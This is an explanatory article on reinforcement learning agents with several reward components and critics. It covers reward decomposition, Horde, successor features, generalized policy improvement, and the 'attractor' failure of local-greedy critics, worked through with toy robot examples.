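# Agents with several value functions: how separate critics are combined, and whether the result is one agent or a coalition

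## An agent with several rewards and several value functions

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. Reward is usually a single number per time step, and the agent usually learns a single estimate of how much reward lies ahead. Some agents instead receive several rewards, such as one for progress and another for safety, and learn a separate estimate for each. They then need a rule for choosing one action based on these estimates. Engineers build agents this way mostly because separate estimates make an agent's behavior easier to understand and let them reuse parts of one agent in another. But the design leaves it unclear whether the agent is one decision-maker that evaluates its rewards separately or several decision-makers that share control of its actions.

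### States, rewards and values

In a made-up example, a small robot lives in a walled yard with a feeder at one end and a water tap at the other. It gets a food reward when it eats and a water reward when it drinks, and it cannot be in both places at once. Real machines have the same difficulty. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* lists charging, temperature control, housework and replacing parts as conflicting demands on a single body.

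At each time step the robot is in a *state* $s$, which includes everything that affects what can happen next, such as its position in the yard. It takes an *action* $a$, and the environment responds with a new state $s'$ and a numerical *reward* $r$. The robot's *policy* $\pi$ is its rule for choosing actions. For each state, it gives either an action or a probability for each possible action.

What the robot tries to maximize is the *return*, the sum of all later rewards with distant ones counting for less:

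$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a meal that comes ten steps later than another counts for about a third as much.

A *value function* gives the return that the agent can expect from a state if it follows a policy $\pi$ from then on. The *Q-value* $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ afterwards. Reward and value can differ. The robot gets no reward while it crosses the yard towards the tap, but every step of the walk can have a high value.

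The *critic* is the part of the agent that learns a value function. The *actor* is the part that holds the policy and picks actions. Training uses the critic's value estimates to shift the actor towards actions with higher estimated values. Many simple agents have no separate actor. They compute a Q-value for every available action and choose the action with the highest one, which researchers call acting greedily.

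### Learning one step at a time

A critic does not need to wait for the whole return before it learns. In temporal-difference learning it corrects its estimate after every step, using the reward that has just arrived and its own estimate for what comes next:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,]$$

Here $a'$ is the next action, and the step size $\alpha$ sets how far the estimate moves. The expression in square brackets is the temporal-difference error, the difference between the old estimate and a slightly better-informed one.

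The formula does not specify which next action to use. On-policy learning estimates the value of the policy the agent is following, including its experiments and mistakes. The Sarsa algorithm does this by using the next action the agent takes. Off-policy learning estimates the value of one policy from experience that a different policy produced. Q-learning, the best-known case, uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whether or not the agent then takes it.

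Now let the reward be a vector, with one entry for food and one for water. The formal model is a multi-objective Markov decision process, which, as *Utility-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) defines it, matches the ordinary model of states, actions and transitions in everything except that the reward has several entries. Each entry gets its own critic, and the update runs once for each:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\,], \qquad i \in \{\text{food}, \text{water}\}$$

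Suppose the robot starts in the middle of the yard, walks to the feeder and eats, and will walk to the tap next. With $\alpha = 0.5$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and invented starting estimates, the step looks like this.

| | Food critic | Water critic | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old estimate for walking to the feeder | 2.0 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| Reward | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Estimate for the next action, walking to the tap | 1.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
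| Reward plus 0.9 × next estimate | 1.9 | 3.6 | 5.5 |
| Temporal-difference error | −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| New estimate | 1.95 | 3.3 | 5.25 |

The food estimate fell although the robot had just eaten, and the water estimate rose although the robot had drunk nothing. Both critics predict future reward based on what the whole robot will do, and the robot was about to leave the feeder for the tap.

The last column is also what a single critic would have computed if it had started at 5.0 and received the total reward of 1. This is no accident of the numbers. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove that when the total reward is a weighted sum of components, the Q-value of any policy is the same weighted sum of component Q-values:

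$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\,Q_i^{\pi}(s,a)$$

The proof uses only the fact that the expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations. Each component can be any function of the state, as long as the components add up to the total. But the theorem requires every critic to evaluate the same policy $\pi$. If each critic uses the next action that is best for its own reward (local-greedy learning) rather than the action the whole agent would take (shared-policy learning), the sum may be a return that no single policy can achieve.

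### Adding rewards, adding critics, competing policies

Descriptions of agents with "multiple objectives" cover at least three different designs, and the differences matter for everything that follows.

The simplest design adds the reward components together before learning. Most reinforcement learning already works this way, even when it isn't described as having several objectives. In Lunar Lander, a standard test in which the agent lands a small spacecraft, MacGlashan and colleagues count separate terms for landing, crashing, main-engine use, side-engine use, angle, position, velocity and the contact of each leg. An ordinary agent receives only their total. Our robot would receive the sum of its food and water rewards and learn one critic from it, with no separate estimate for water. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues criticize this loss of information in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning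 via Reward Decomposition*. When a car in a racing game swerves, a single Q-value doesn't show whether it was heading for the goal or avoiding an obstacle.

A designer can also keep the components apart during learning and add the critics afterwards. MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe that fits many existing algorithms: give the critic network one output per reward component, update each output with its own reward, and take the weighted sum whenever the actor needs training. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) applies the same idea to a robot that looks at a scene through a camera. Each reward component has its own network, which assigns a value to every pixel, and the robot acts at the pixel where the summed value is highest. In the ideal case such an agent behaves just like one that learned from the total. It merely has an itemized version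 of the same estimate. The itemizing does buy some flexibility, because the weights stay outside the critics. If the designer doubles the weight on water, the critics can give the value of the robot's current policy under the new weights at once. (Finding the best policy for those weights takes more learning, since the critics have to catch up once the robot starts to behave differently.)

Combining several values into one number is called scalarization, and a weighted sum is one way to do it. According to *Issues with Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024), most value-based methods for several objectives scalarize each action's value vector and choose the action with the highest result.

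With competing policies, by contrast, each component has its own preferred action, and the agent has to choose which one to take. *Modular Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decision Values* (2017) defines a vector of Q-functions, one per objective, and a separate vector of actions, each optimal for one objective. A critic whose estimates or preferences influence the agent's action in this way is a *module*, and the rule or learned component that produces the final action is the *arbiter*.

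Simpkins and Isbell (2019) built an agent of this kind in *Composable Modular Reinforcement Learning*. It controls a bunny on a five-by-five grid, with one module that learns to find food and another that learns to avoid a wolf. The food module can ignore the wolf and the wolf module can ignore the food, so each has 625 possible states, compared with 15,625 for the whole problem. The arbiter also learns, using its own reward. At every step it picks a module, and the bunny takes the action that module ranks highest.

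We can see how this differs from adding critics if the robot's yard also has a shed with a fair amount of both food and water. The estimates below are again invented.

| Destination | Food estimate | Water estimate | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeder | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| Tap | 1 | 6 | 7 |
| Shed | 5 | 5 | 10 |

A robot that adds its critics' values goes to the shed. If the robot has competing policies instead, the food module proposes the feeder and the water module proposes the tap. An arbiter that can only choose between modules will therefore never send it to the shed. Simpkins and Isbell acknowledge that their own algorithm has this limitation, since the best action in a state may be one that no module proposes.

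One advantage of competing policies is that they don't depend on the scale of the rewards. If the water reward is multiplied by ten, as might happen if a different programmer had written that part, the sums become 16 for the feeder, 61 for the tap and 55 for the shed. The robot that adds its critics now goes to the tap, but the two modules' proposals don't change. Simpkins and Isbell ran this test on the bunny by multiplying the wolf-avoiding module's reward by ten. The agent that summed its modules' Q-values settled at a lower score than before, while the agent with the arbiter showed no loss. The grid is tiny, and they had to write a separate reward for the arbiter by hand, so the experiment is better evidence about scale than about which design works best in general.

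An agent with several critics can still have only one goal, so the number of critics does not show which design it has. For example, soft actor-critic, a widely used algorithm that MacGlashan and colleagues adapted, trains two critics on the same total reward and uses the lower estimate to guard against overestimation.

### Would the robot delete its water critic?

Suppose the robot can change its own software by deleting its water critic, after which the food critic alone would guide its choices. Would the robot do so, and which critic's estimate would determine the choice?

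A robot that learned from food plus water as a single number has no water critic to delete. For a robot that adds its critics, deletion is one more action with a food value and a water value. After the deletion it would head for the feeder, so let deletion be worth what the feeder is worth in the table, 6 for food and 1 for water. The sum is 7, against 10 for leaving the software alone and going to the shed, and the robot keeps its water critic. But if the robot's modules take turns and the food module happens to be in control, only the food column counts. Deletion then scores 6 and the shed 5, and the water critic goes. The critics and their estimates are the same in both cases. (Both cases also assume that the critics can foresee the effects of an action the robot has never tried, which is a lot to ask of a learned estimate.)

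MacGlashan and colleagues define the *influence* of a reward component in a given state as the distance between the best action with all components and the best action without that one. Computing this exactly would require solving the whole problem again without the component, so in practice they compare the directions in which training would push the actor's action with and without it. A component can have low influence because another outweighs it, or because its value is nearly the same whatever the agent does, even if that value is large. For example, when a robot is standing in the rain, its water critic might predict plenty of water from every action and so hardly affect where the robot goes.

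Influence measures how much behaviour would change, but it doesn't show whether the agent would choose that change. The practical shortcut also leaves the remaining critics unchanged, even though they learned their estimates while the deleted component still shaped behaviour. For instance, the robot's food critic would predict meals as if the robot still stopped to drink.

The possible answers range from a unified maximizer to a coalition. A *unified maximizer* is an agent whose choices over time can all be described as maximizing the expected value of one fixed utility function, which scores outcomes. A *coalition* is an agent whose choices result from parts with different goals that vote, bargain, veto or take turns, and those choices need not fit any single utility function. Simpkins and Isbell take the coalition view, calling an agent a "society" of modules and treating action selection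 as a problem of social choice, the theory of how groups reach decisions.

Their own bunny shows that an agent's architecture doesn't settle whether it is one agent or a coalition. Its modules have separate goals and take turns, which looks like a coalition, but the arbiter learns to assign the turns to maximize a single reward of its own: 1 for finding food, 0 for meeting the wolf, and 0.5 for any other step. Formal tests of unity therefore look at an agent's pattern of choices. By that standard, the robot that adds its critics is a unified maximizer, provided that the weights stay fixed and both critics accurately value the policy the robot actually follows. It would still be one with fifty critics, though an agent with only two can be a coalition. Whether the water critic survives depends on how the critics were trained and on the rule that combines them.

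## Learning many predictions in one network

The update that trained the robot's food and water critics works for any number the robot can measure. A critic could learn to predict how much light will fall on a sensor, or how many seconds remain before the robot hits a wall, whether or not the robot is trying to increase either quantity. One stream of experience can train hundreds of these critics at once, and most of them need not affect what the robot does.

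### General value functions and Horde

A *general value function* is a value function for any chosen signal, under any chosen policy and any rule for when to stop counting. Sutton, Modayil and colleagues (2011), in *Horde*, specify one with four functions. The policy $\pi$ says how the agent would behave. The signal $r(s)$ takes the place of reward. The termination function $\gamma(s)$ sets the stopping rule: on arrival in state $s$, counting stops with probability $1-\gamma(s)$. A final amount $z(s)$ goes into the total when it stops. The value is then

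$$q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,\sum_{k=t+1}^{T} r(S_k) + z(S_T)\right]$$

where $T$ is the time at which counting stops and $\pi$ chooses every action after the first. A constant $\gamma$ of 0.9 and a final amount of zero give back the ordinary discounted value, since a one-in-ten chance of stopping at each step shrinks distant rewards exactly as discounting does. Only the counting stops, and the robot carries on. To predict how many more moves a game will last, for example, the signal is 1 per move, the final amount is 0, and counting stops when the game ends.

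The Horde architecture learns many of these functions in parallel, each with a separate learner that Sutton and colleagues call a demon. Each demon has its own four functions and its own weights, but all demons use the same features, computed from the robot's sensors. A *prediction demon* evaluates a policy specified in advance, while a *control demon* learns the policy that maximizes its own signal. Since the robot can behave in only one way at a time, nearly all of this learning is off-policy. A demon that predicts the effects of driving forward learns from the moments when the robot happens to drive forward. Simpler off-policy methods can become unstable when they work from features instead of exact states, so each demon keeps a second set of weights to correct its updates.

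Sutton and colleagues tested the design on the Critterbot, a three-wheeled robot with sensors for light, heat, sound, magnetic fields and nearby obstacles. One demon predicted the time to reach an obstacle under a policy of always driving forward. Its signal was 1 per time step until the front proximity sensor passed a threshold, so its value was a number of steps. The predictions came to match the measured times, even though the robot was cycling between forward, reverse and rest. Another demon predicted how long the robot would take to stop spinning, and it adjusted when the experimenters moved the robot from carpet into the air and then onto a wooden floor. Each test ran a single demon, so the tests show that a value function can express such predictions but provide little evidence about learning many at once.

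The parallel test trained eight control demons at once, each to maximize a different sensor reading. The robot spun left, spun right or stopped at random for 100,000 steps of about a tenth of a second each. Occasionally the experimenters paused learning and let one demon's policy control the robot for 250 steps. All eight policies ended up close to the best possible. Learning one such policy while following it took about 25,000 steps, so learning eight in a row would have taken about 200,000. In another test, the robot drove at random near a bright lamp for eight and a half hours. A control demon trained on the recording could then typically turn the robot around and drive it straight to the light.

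White, Modayil and Sutton (2012), in *Scaling Life-long Off-policy Learning*, showed that a robot could learn hundreds of predictions at once. They combined 53 sensors, five constant policies and three discount factors into 795 predictions, which the robot learned over 7.3 hours in a two-metre pen. A full round of updates took 45 milliseconds on a laptop, less than half of the 100 milliseconds available. By the end, the average squared error was below the variance of the predicted quantities, so the predictions were more accurate overall than always guessing the mean. That is a weak standard, but the team did not tune individual predictions. Earlier runs with larger step sizes had diverged.

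The team then trained 1,000 predictions, each for a different randomly generated policy. Each round took 85 milliseconds on a desktop computer. The robot could not try out that many policies, so the team assessed accuracy less directly, by tracking an internal estimate of the learning error that had followed the real test error in an earlier run.

### Shared layers and separate heads

The robot's demons couldn't disturb each other's learning, because their shared features were fixed in advance and each demon adjusted only its own weights. A neural network usually learns its features too. Its shared layers turn an observation into a list of, say, 256 numbers, and each *value head* is a small final layer that turns this list into one set of value estimates. An extra head adds little to the network's size or computation. With ten actions, a simple head adds 256 × 10 weights and ten offsets,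 or 2,570 numbers, to a network that may have millions, and the shared layers still process each observation only once.

But the heads now train the same shared weights. Suppose the shared layers consist of one weight $\theta$, which turns an input $x$ into $h = \theta x$, and two heads give the estimates $u_1 h$ and $u_2 h$. If their temporal-difference errors are $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$, a training step changes the shared weight by

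$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(\delta_1 u_1 + \delta_2 u_2)\,x$$

Let $x$, $u_1$ and $u_2$ all be 1, $\delta_1$ be 0.5 and $\delta_2$ be −5. The shared weight falls, although a rise would have helped correct the first head's estimate, which was already too low. In this way, a head with a large or noisy signal can spoil the features another head depends on, even if the two signals are unrelated.

Training one head can also improve the others, since features that are useful for one prediction are often useful for another. This makes experiments hard to interpret. *When should agents explore?* (2021) gave a game-playing agent a second head for novelty reward and warned against comparing that agent directly with agents that lacked one, because the extra head might have improved the shared features regardless of its effect on exploration.

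Separate heads are impractical when there are endlessly many things to predict, such as how soon the robot can reach each point in the yard. A *universal value function approximator* takes the state and the goal as inputs and gives the value for that goal. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) describes it as an infinite Horde. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (2017) explains that each goal has its own reward function, and that a goal is drawn at the start of each training episode and kept to the end. A common design, described for industrial control in *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025), converts the state and the goal into separate lists of numbers and learns a function that combines them. Similar goals then get similar values, including goals the agent has never practised. *Hierarchical Universal Value Function Approximators* (2024)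 tested this by learning from a Horde trained to reach 30 pellets and then estimating values for 120 others. These estimates were accurate, and the policies derived from them were comparable to the correct ones.

### Separating novelty from score

Two agents that played Atari games show why designers have split rewards between critics, and how much the split itself achieved.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) describes an agent given a second reward, for novelty, to help it explore games in which points are rare. A network with random, frozen weights turns each screen into a list of numbers, and another network learns to predict that list. The novelty reward is the size of the prediction error, which is large on unfamiliar screens. The agent's critic had two heads, one for each reward, and training used the sum of their outputs.

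The reason for the split was the end of the game. A risky jump towards a secret room can be worth making even if the agent often dies, because there will be new things to find in the next game as well, so the novelty return should continue past "game over". The return from points should stop there. Otherwise the agent could profit from collecting an early reward, dying on purpose and starting again. A single head can't follow both rules. (Two heads can also use different discount factors.)

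When both returns stopped at the end of the game, a single head did slightly better than two, contrary to what Burda and colleagues had expected. Letting the novelty return continue past the end of the game helped the agent find more rooms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, but its average score stayed about the same. The finished system averaged 8,152 points in that game, compared with 2,497 for the same learning algorithm without a novelty reward and 4,753 for an average human player. That difference comes from the whole method, and the second head alone had little detectable effect in the experiments.

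The split mattered more in Agent57, the first agent to score above the human benchmark on all 57 games of a standard Atari set. Its predecessor trained one network to estimate values for many mixtures of game reward and novelty reward, and learning could become unstable when the two differed in scale or noise. Puigdomènech Badia, Piot and colleagues (2020), in *Agent57*, gave each reward a complete network of its own and added the results:

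$$Q(s,a) = Q_{\text{game}}(s,a) + \beta_j\,Q_{\text{novelty}}(s,a)$$

The factor $\beta_j$ sets how much novelty counts in mixture $j$. Both networks evaluate the policy that is greedy for the sum, so this is shared-policy learning. Puigdomènech Badia and colleagues prove that under plain gradient descent the split agent optimizes the same objective as the single network. The split still changes learning, because each network can adapt to the scale and variance of its own reward. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) says the main reason for the split is to keep the gradients of the two parts from interfering with each other.

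The Agent57 team isolated the effect in a small test room where touching a single coin earned a point and ended the episode. The best policy for points goes straight to the coin, while the best policy for a large novelty reward avoids it and visits every other square. With a single network, the first policy became harder to learn as the novelty reward grew, whereas separate networks worked across a much wider range of novelty-reward scales. On ten Atari games that the team selected to test hard exploration and the handling of long-delayed rewards, removing the separate networks reduced Agent57's performance by more than 20%.

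Designers still use the arrangement. *TABX* (2026), a simulator for battles between teams of learning agents, includes random network distillation as a standard method for exploration. The implementation calculates how much better an action turned out than the critic expected, separately for each of the two rewards, then adds the results to train the policy.

### Successor features

In Agent57 the designers chose the list of mixtures before training. *Successor features* let them choose the weights afterwards. Suppose the reward for each step is a weighted sum of measurable features, $r = \phi_1 w_1 + \phi_2 w_2 + \dots = \phi^\top w$. In the yard, $\phi$ could be the amounts of food and water that the robot takes in. For a fixed policy, the value is then a weighted sum too, as it was for reward components:

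$$
\begin{aligned}
Q^\pi_w(s,a) &= \mathbb{E}\,[\,\phi_{1}^\top w + \gamma\,\phi_{2}^\top w + \gamma^2 \phi_{3}^\top w + \dots\,] \\
&= \mathbb{E}\,[\,\phi_{1} + \gamma\,\phi_{2} + \gamma^2 \phi_{3} + \dots\,]^\top w \\
&= \psi^\pi(s,a)^\top w
\end{aligned}
$$

where $\phi_1, \phi_2, \dots$ in these lines are the feature vectors at successive steps. The weights are the same at every step, so they can move outside the expectation. What remains is the vector $\psi^\pi(s,a)$, the successor features, and it contains no weights at all. Each entry predicts the discounted total of one feature. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that each entry is a general value function with that feature as its signal. An agent can therefore learn $\psi$ with the update that trained the food and water critics, putting features in the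 place of rewards.

In a made-up example, the robot is at a fork and $\gamma = 0.9$. If it turns left and then follows its usual policy, it drinks 1 unit of water on the first step, eats 10 units of food on the second, and gets nothing more. The successor features of turning left are 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9 for food and 1 for water. If it turns right, it gets 3 units of food and 5 of water on the first step and nothing afterwards.

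| Action | Food | Water | Value at weights (1, 1) | Value at weights (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 9 | 1 | 10 | 11 |
| Right | 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 |

With equal weights, the robot turns left. On a hot day its designer doubles the weight on water, and the robot turns right at the next step without further learning. A critic trained only on the total would have to learn the new values from experience. Barreto and colleagues also mention hunger and thirst as a natural source of changing weights. If nobody gives the agent its new weights, it can estimate them by fitting observed rewards to the features, which is easier than relearning the values.

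The robot can only value what its features record, so if no feature records warmth, no choice of weights can make it value a sunny corner for its warmth. The values in the table are also still those of the old policy, which may be a poor one for the new weights.

### Generalized policy improvement

Barreto and colleagues reduce that second problem by storing a library of policies, each with its own successor features. When new weights arrive, the agent computes the value of every action under every stored policy and takes the action with the highest value anywhere in the list:

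$$\pi(s) \in \arg\max_a\,\max_i\,\psi^{\pi_i}(s,a)^\top w$$

They call this *generalized policy improvement* and prove that the resulting policy is at least as good as every policy in the library, from every state. The agent can always continue with the stored policy that looks best from its current state, and it switches only when another looks at least as good. Because it can switch at each step, it can do better than any single stored policy.

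If the value estimates can be wrong by up to $\epsilon$, the guarantee weakens by $2\epsilon/(1-\gamma)$. This is $20\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.9$ and $200\epsilon$ at $\gamma = 0.99$, so small errors can make the guarantee useless for agents that look far ahead.

Even with perfect estimates, an agent that does as well as the policies in its library may not do very well. In the earlier yard example, the feeder and the tap were each worth 7 to a robot that weighted food and water equally, while the shed was worth 10. If the library has one policy that walks to the feeder and one that walks to the tap, and the shed is several steps away, both policies would turn back after a first step towards the shed. That step therefore appears to waste time, and the robot never heads for the shed.

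A second theorem bounds this loss. Compared with the best policy for the new weights, generalized policy improvement loses at most

$$\frac{2}{1-\gamma}\left(\phi_{\max}\,\min_j \lVert w - w_j\rVert + \epsilon\right)$$

where $\phi_{\max}$ is the greatest length of a feature vector and $w_j$ are the weights for which the agent has already learned an optimal policy. An agent should do well if it has practised for similar weights. The bound is loose, however. With $\gamma = 0.9$, perfect estimates, and features and weights no longer than 1, the return can't exceed 10, and the bound already permits a loss of 10 once the nearest practised weights are 0.5 away.

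The measured results look better than the bound. Barreto and colleagues had an agent collect three kinds of object in four simulated rooms, with the objects' rewards changing every 20,000 steps, 250 times in total. The agent's average return was more than double that of a method that reused old policies without successor features. That method's return was roughly double that of ordinary Q-learning. In another test, a simulated arm that trained on reaching four targets also improved at reaching eight it had never trained on.

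Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly extended these two ideas. *A Unified Framework for Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) places them among the methods that let an agent respond to a new reward function without further training. The agent estimates the weights, then applies generalized policy improvement. *Saliency-Guided Representation with Consistency Policy Learning for Visual Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers agents that learn from images before they have a task. It proves a bound on how far such a policy can fall short, which depends on the errors in the successor features and holds if the reward is linear in the features. *Full-Gradient Successor Feature Learning for Multi-Task Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works with a finite set of feature outcomes and predicts how often each will occur, so a new task can assign any reward to each outcome. *Robust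 Successor Features* (2026) builds on universal successor features, which take a description of the policy as an input so that the library need not be a fixed list. If that description is the new task's weights, the result is a universal value function.

Other papers cover agents that share an environment. *Successor Features for Transfer in Alternating Markov Games* (2025) applies successor features to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In *Is Per-Agent Policy Composition Safe?* (2026), the agents cooperate, and each one's successor features depend on what its teammates do. If the teammates receive new objectives, the old predictions can become wrong even if the physical environment hasn't changed, so the paper's method adds information about the teammates as an input. The same dependence would exist if the teammates were other modules inside one agent.

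### Which heads affect action

An agent with a thousand value functions may still have no internal conflict. White and colleagues built a robot that learned hundreds of predictions while a random rule drove it around its pen, and none of the predictions affected where it went. Horde's control demons each had their own goal, but they too had no influence on the robot until an experimenter gave one of them control. *Hybrid Reward Architecture for Reinforcement Learning* (2017) draws a similar contrast between Horde, which builds up general knowledge, and its own architecture, whose heads learn parts of the reward in order to control the agent.

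The difference between a head that only predicts and one that guides the agent's behaviour is less clear when heads share layers, because even a purely predictive head changes the features that the policy uses. But such a head is trained to be accurate, not to make the agent raise the quantity it predicts. A head that predicts collisions may help a robot's network to represent walls, but its training doesn't favour more collisions or fewer. One way to tell the two roles apart is to alter one head's output while holding everything else fixed. If neither the agent's next action nor the training of its actor changes, the head only supplies features or informs an observer.

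By that test, both value heads in random network distillation affect action, because together they train the actor that picks the moves. Their rewards can favor different actions. To finish the first level of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent has to save two keys for the last doors and give up the points it could earn by using them sooner. Burda and colleagues found that the novelty reward for saving keys was too small to make up for those lost points, and the agent rarely finished the level. They also noticed that after collecting the points it could reliably get, the agent often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull, perhaps because dangerous situations were still rare in its experience.

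A head can move from one role to the other without retraining. Sutton and colleagues suggest varying a robot's behaviour according to its predicted times to impact and to a full stop. A rule that brakes when the two times get close would give both predictions an effect on action, though the goal of avoiding a crash would be in the rule, not in the predictions. With successor features, changing one weight is enough to switch a head's role. At weights (1, 0), the robot at the fork turns left whatever its water head predicts. At (1, 2), the same head with the same estimates makes the robot turn right, even though left is better for food.

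## What each critic assumes about who will choose later actions

The value of an action depends on what the robot does afterwards, so every critic needs an assumption about the robot's later choices. A local-greedy food critic assumes that the robot will always do what is best for food, while a shared-policy critic bases its estimate on what the robot as a whole will do. The robot adds up its critics' estimates in both cases, but the sums differ. With local-greedy critics, the robot can end up standing still forever between its feeder and its tap.

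### Q-decomposition

*Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) describes an agent built from simpler subagents, each with its own reward function and learning process. At every step, each subagent reports a Q-value for every available action, and a central arbiter takes the action with the highest sum. Because the reports cover all the actions, the arbiter can choose a compromise that is no subagent's favourite.

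The agent as a whole reaches the best policy for the total reward if each subagent runs Sarsa on its own reward (shared-policy learning), but generally not if each runs Q-learning (local-greedy learning).

Nathan Sprague and Dana Ballard published an equivalent method in the same year and called it GM-Sarsa, for "greatest mass". According to Simpkins and Isbell, researchers have since used it to schedule eye movements, control robots, plan maintenance in the petroleum industry and plan interactive stories.

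### The maximum of a sum and the sum of maxima

Write $Q_\Sigma = \sum_i w_i Q_i$ for the weighted sum of the critics, and let $a^*$ be the action with the highest sum in the next state $s'$. In shared-policy learning every critic updates towards the value of $a^*$:

$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r_i + \gamma\,Q_i(s',a^*)\,]$$

Multiplying each line by its weight and adding them up gives

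$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_\Sigma(s,a) + \alpha\,[\,r + \gamma\,\max_{a'} Q_\Sigma(s',a')\,]$$

because $a^*$ is by definition the action that maximizes the sum. This is ordinary Q-learning on the total reward. Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, call the separate critics advisors, and they prove that the summed values of such an agent converge to those of the best overall policy. Laroche and colleagues also prove the equivalence of the updates themselves, so the agent matches a single Q-learner at every step and not only at the end. (Sarsa proper also counts the agent's random experiments, so those have to die away before it reaches the same optimum.)

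In local-greedy learning each critic uses its own best next action, and the sum becomes

$$Q_\Sigma(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q_\Sigma(s,a) + \alpha\,\Big[\,r + \gamma\,\sum_i w_i \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a')\,\Big]$$

Local-greedy critics each take their own maximum before the values are summed. In the earlier yard table, the maximum of the sums is 10, at the shed. The sum of the maxima is 12, from 6 for food at the feeder and 6 for water at the tap, but the robot can't get both because it can't be in two places at once. If no weight is negative, the sum of the maxima is never below the maximum of the sums, and the two are equal only if some action is best for every critic with positive weight. Local-greedy critics therefore overestimate the value of states that lead to disagreement. More experience doesn't remove the error, because each critic correctly estimates what the robot could collect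 if that critic alone determined its actions.

The proof for shared-policy learning requires the total reward to be a weighted sum of the components with fixed weights. It also requires the critics to share a discount factor, because otherwise $\gamma$ can't be factored out of the sum. If food is discounted at 0.9 per step and water at 0.5, the total value no longer follows the ordinary update for any single $\gamma$.

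The most burdensome condition in practice is that every critic must observe the full state. Suppose the food critic observes only the robot's position. Whether the robot is about to leave the feeder for the tap depends on things the critic can't observe, such as whether the tap is running, so the same position is sometimes followed by food and sometimes not. Laroche and colleagues have no guarantee of convergence in this case, although they observed no failures in their experiments. Local-greedy critics can ignore most of the world, provided that what each one observes is enough to predict what it will observe next. They then converge under any fixed arbiter, but to the wrong values. Since small state spaces are a major reason for having separate critics, a designer may prefer local-greedy learning despite the error.

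### Waiting forever between two goals

Laroche and colleagues built a minimal example of the harm the error can cause. Applied to the yard, the example places the robot one step from the feeder and one step from the tap. Reaching either earns 1 and ends the episode. The robot can also wait, which earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, and assuming that the shared policy breaks the tie in favour of the feeder, the fully trained critics give these values.

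| Action | Local-greedy: food | Local-greedy: water | Local-greedy: sum | Shared-policy: food | Shared-policy: water | Shared-policy: sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Go to feeder | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Go to tap | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The local-greedy food critic values waiting at 0.9 because the robot could eat one step later, and the water critic values it at 0.9 because the robot could drink one step later. The robot can't do both on that step. It waits because the two estimates add up to 1.8, but it is then in the same position with the same estimates, so it keeps waiting and its actual return is zero.

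Shared-policy critics correct their own errors. If they started with the local-greedy estimates, the robot would wait at first. Waiting would lead only to more waiting, so each full update would multiply the value of waiting by 0.9. After six updates, the summed value of waiting would have fallen from 1.8 to about 0.96, below the value of acting, and the robot would go and eat.

For goals worth $r_1$ and $r_2$, local-greedy critics value waiting at $\gamma(r_1+r_2)$, so the robot waits forever if

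$$\gamma > \frac{\max(r_1, r_2)}{r_1+r_2}$$

The threshold is 0.5 for equal goals and 0.75 if one is worth three times the other. Laroche and colleagues compare the robot to Buridan's ass, the donkey in philosophy that dies because it can't choose between food and water. The donkey's options are tied, so choosing at random would save it. That wouldn't help the robot, which can get stuck even between unequal goals, because waiting has a higher estimated value than any other action.

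Laroche and colleagues call a state $x$ an *attractor* if

$$\max_a \sum_j w_j Q_j(x,a) \;<\; \gamma \sum_j w_j \max_a Q_j(x,a)$$

where the $Q_j$ are local-greedy values. The left side is the highest sum among the available actions, and the right side is what the critics' sum would be for staying put one step. They prove that an agent with these critics prefers to stay in a state, if it can, exactly when the state is an attractor.

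Attractors are easy to find in mazes. Suppose there is a wall to the south of the agent and one fruit two steps away in each of the other three directions. A step towards one fruit takes the agent further from the other two. At $\gamma = 0.9$ such a step is worth $\gamma + 2\gamma^3 = 2.36$, while bumping into the wall is worth $3\gamma^2 = 2.43$, so the agent bumps into the wall indefinitely. An agent can get stuck even when it has no way to stand still. Laroche and colleagues describe an agent in a two-by-two square with eight fruits around the edge. A fruit is always one step away, but above a discount factor of 0.5 the agent prefers to move to another corner of the square, where its situation is the same.

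Attractors can't occur if no action is ever worse for any critic than losing a turn. Some scheduling problems in which each critic tracks progress on one job meet this condition. Navigation doesn't, because a step towards one place is often a step away from another. In deterministic tasks where every move can be undone and no reward is negative, a discount factor of at most $1/(|A|-1)$ also prevents attractors, where $|A|$ is the number of actions. With four actions the limit is 1/3, at which a reward four steps later than another counts for 1/81 as much.

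### Pac-Boy, with and without noise

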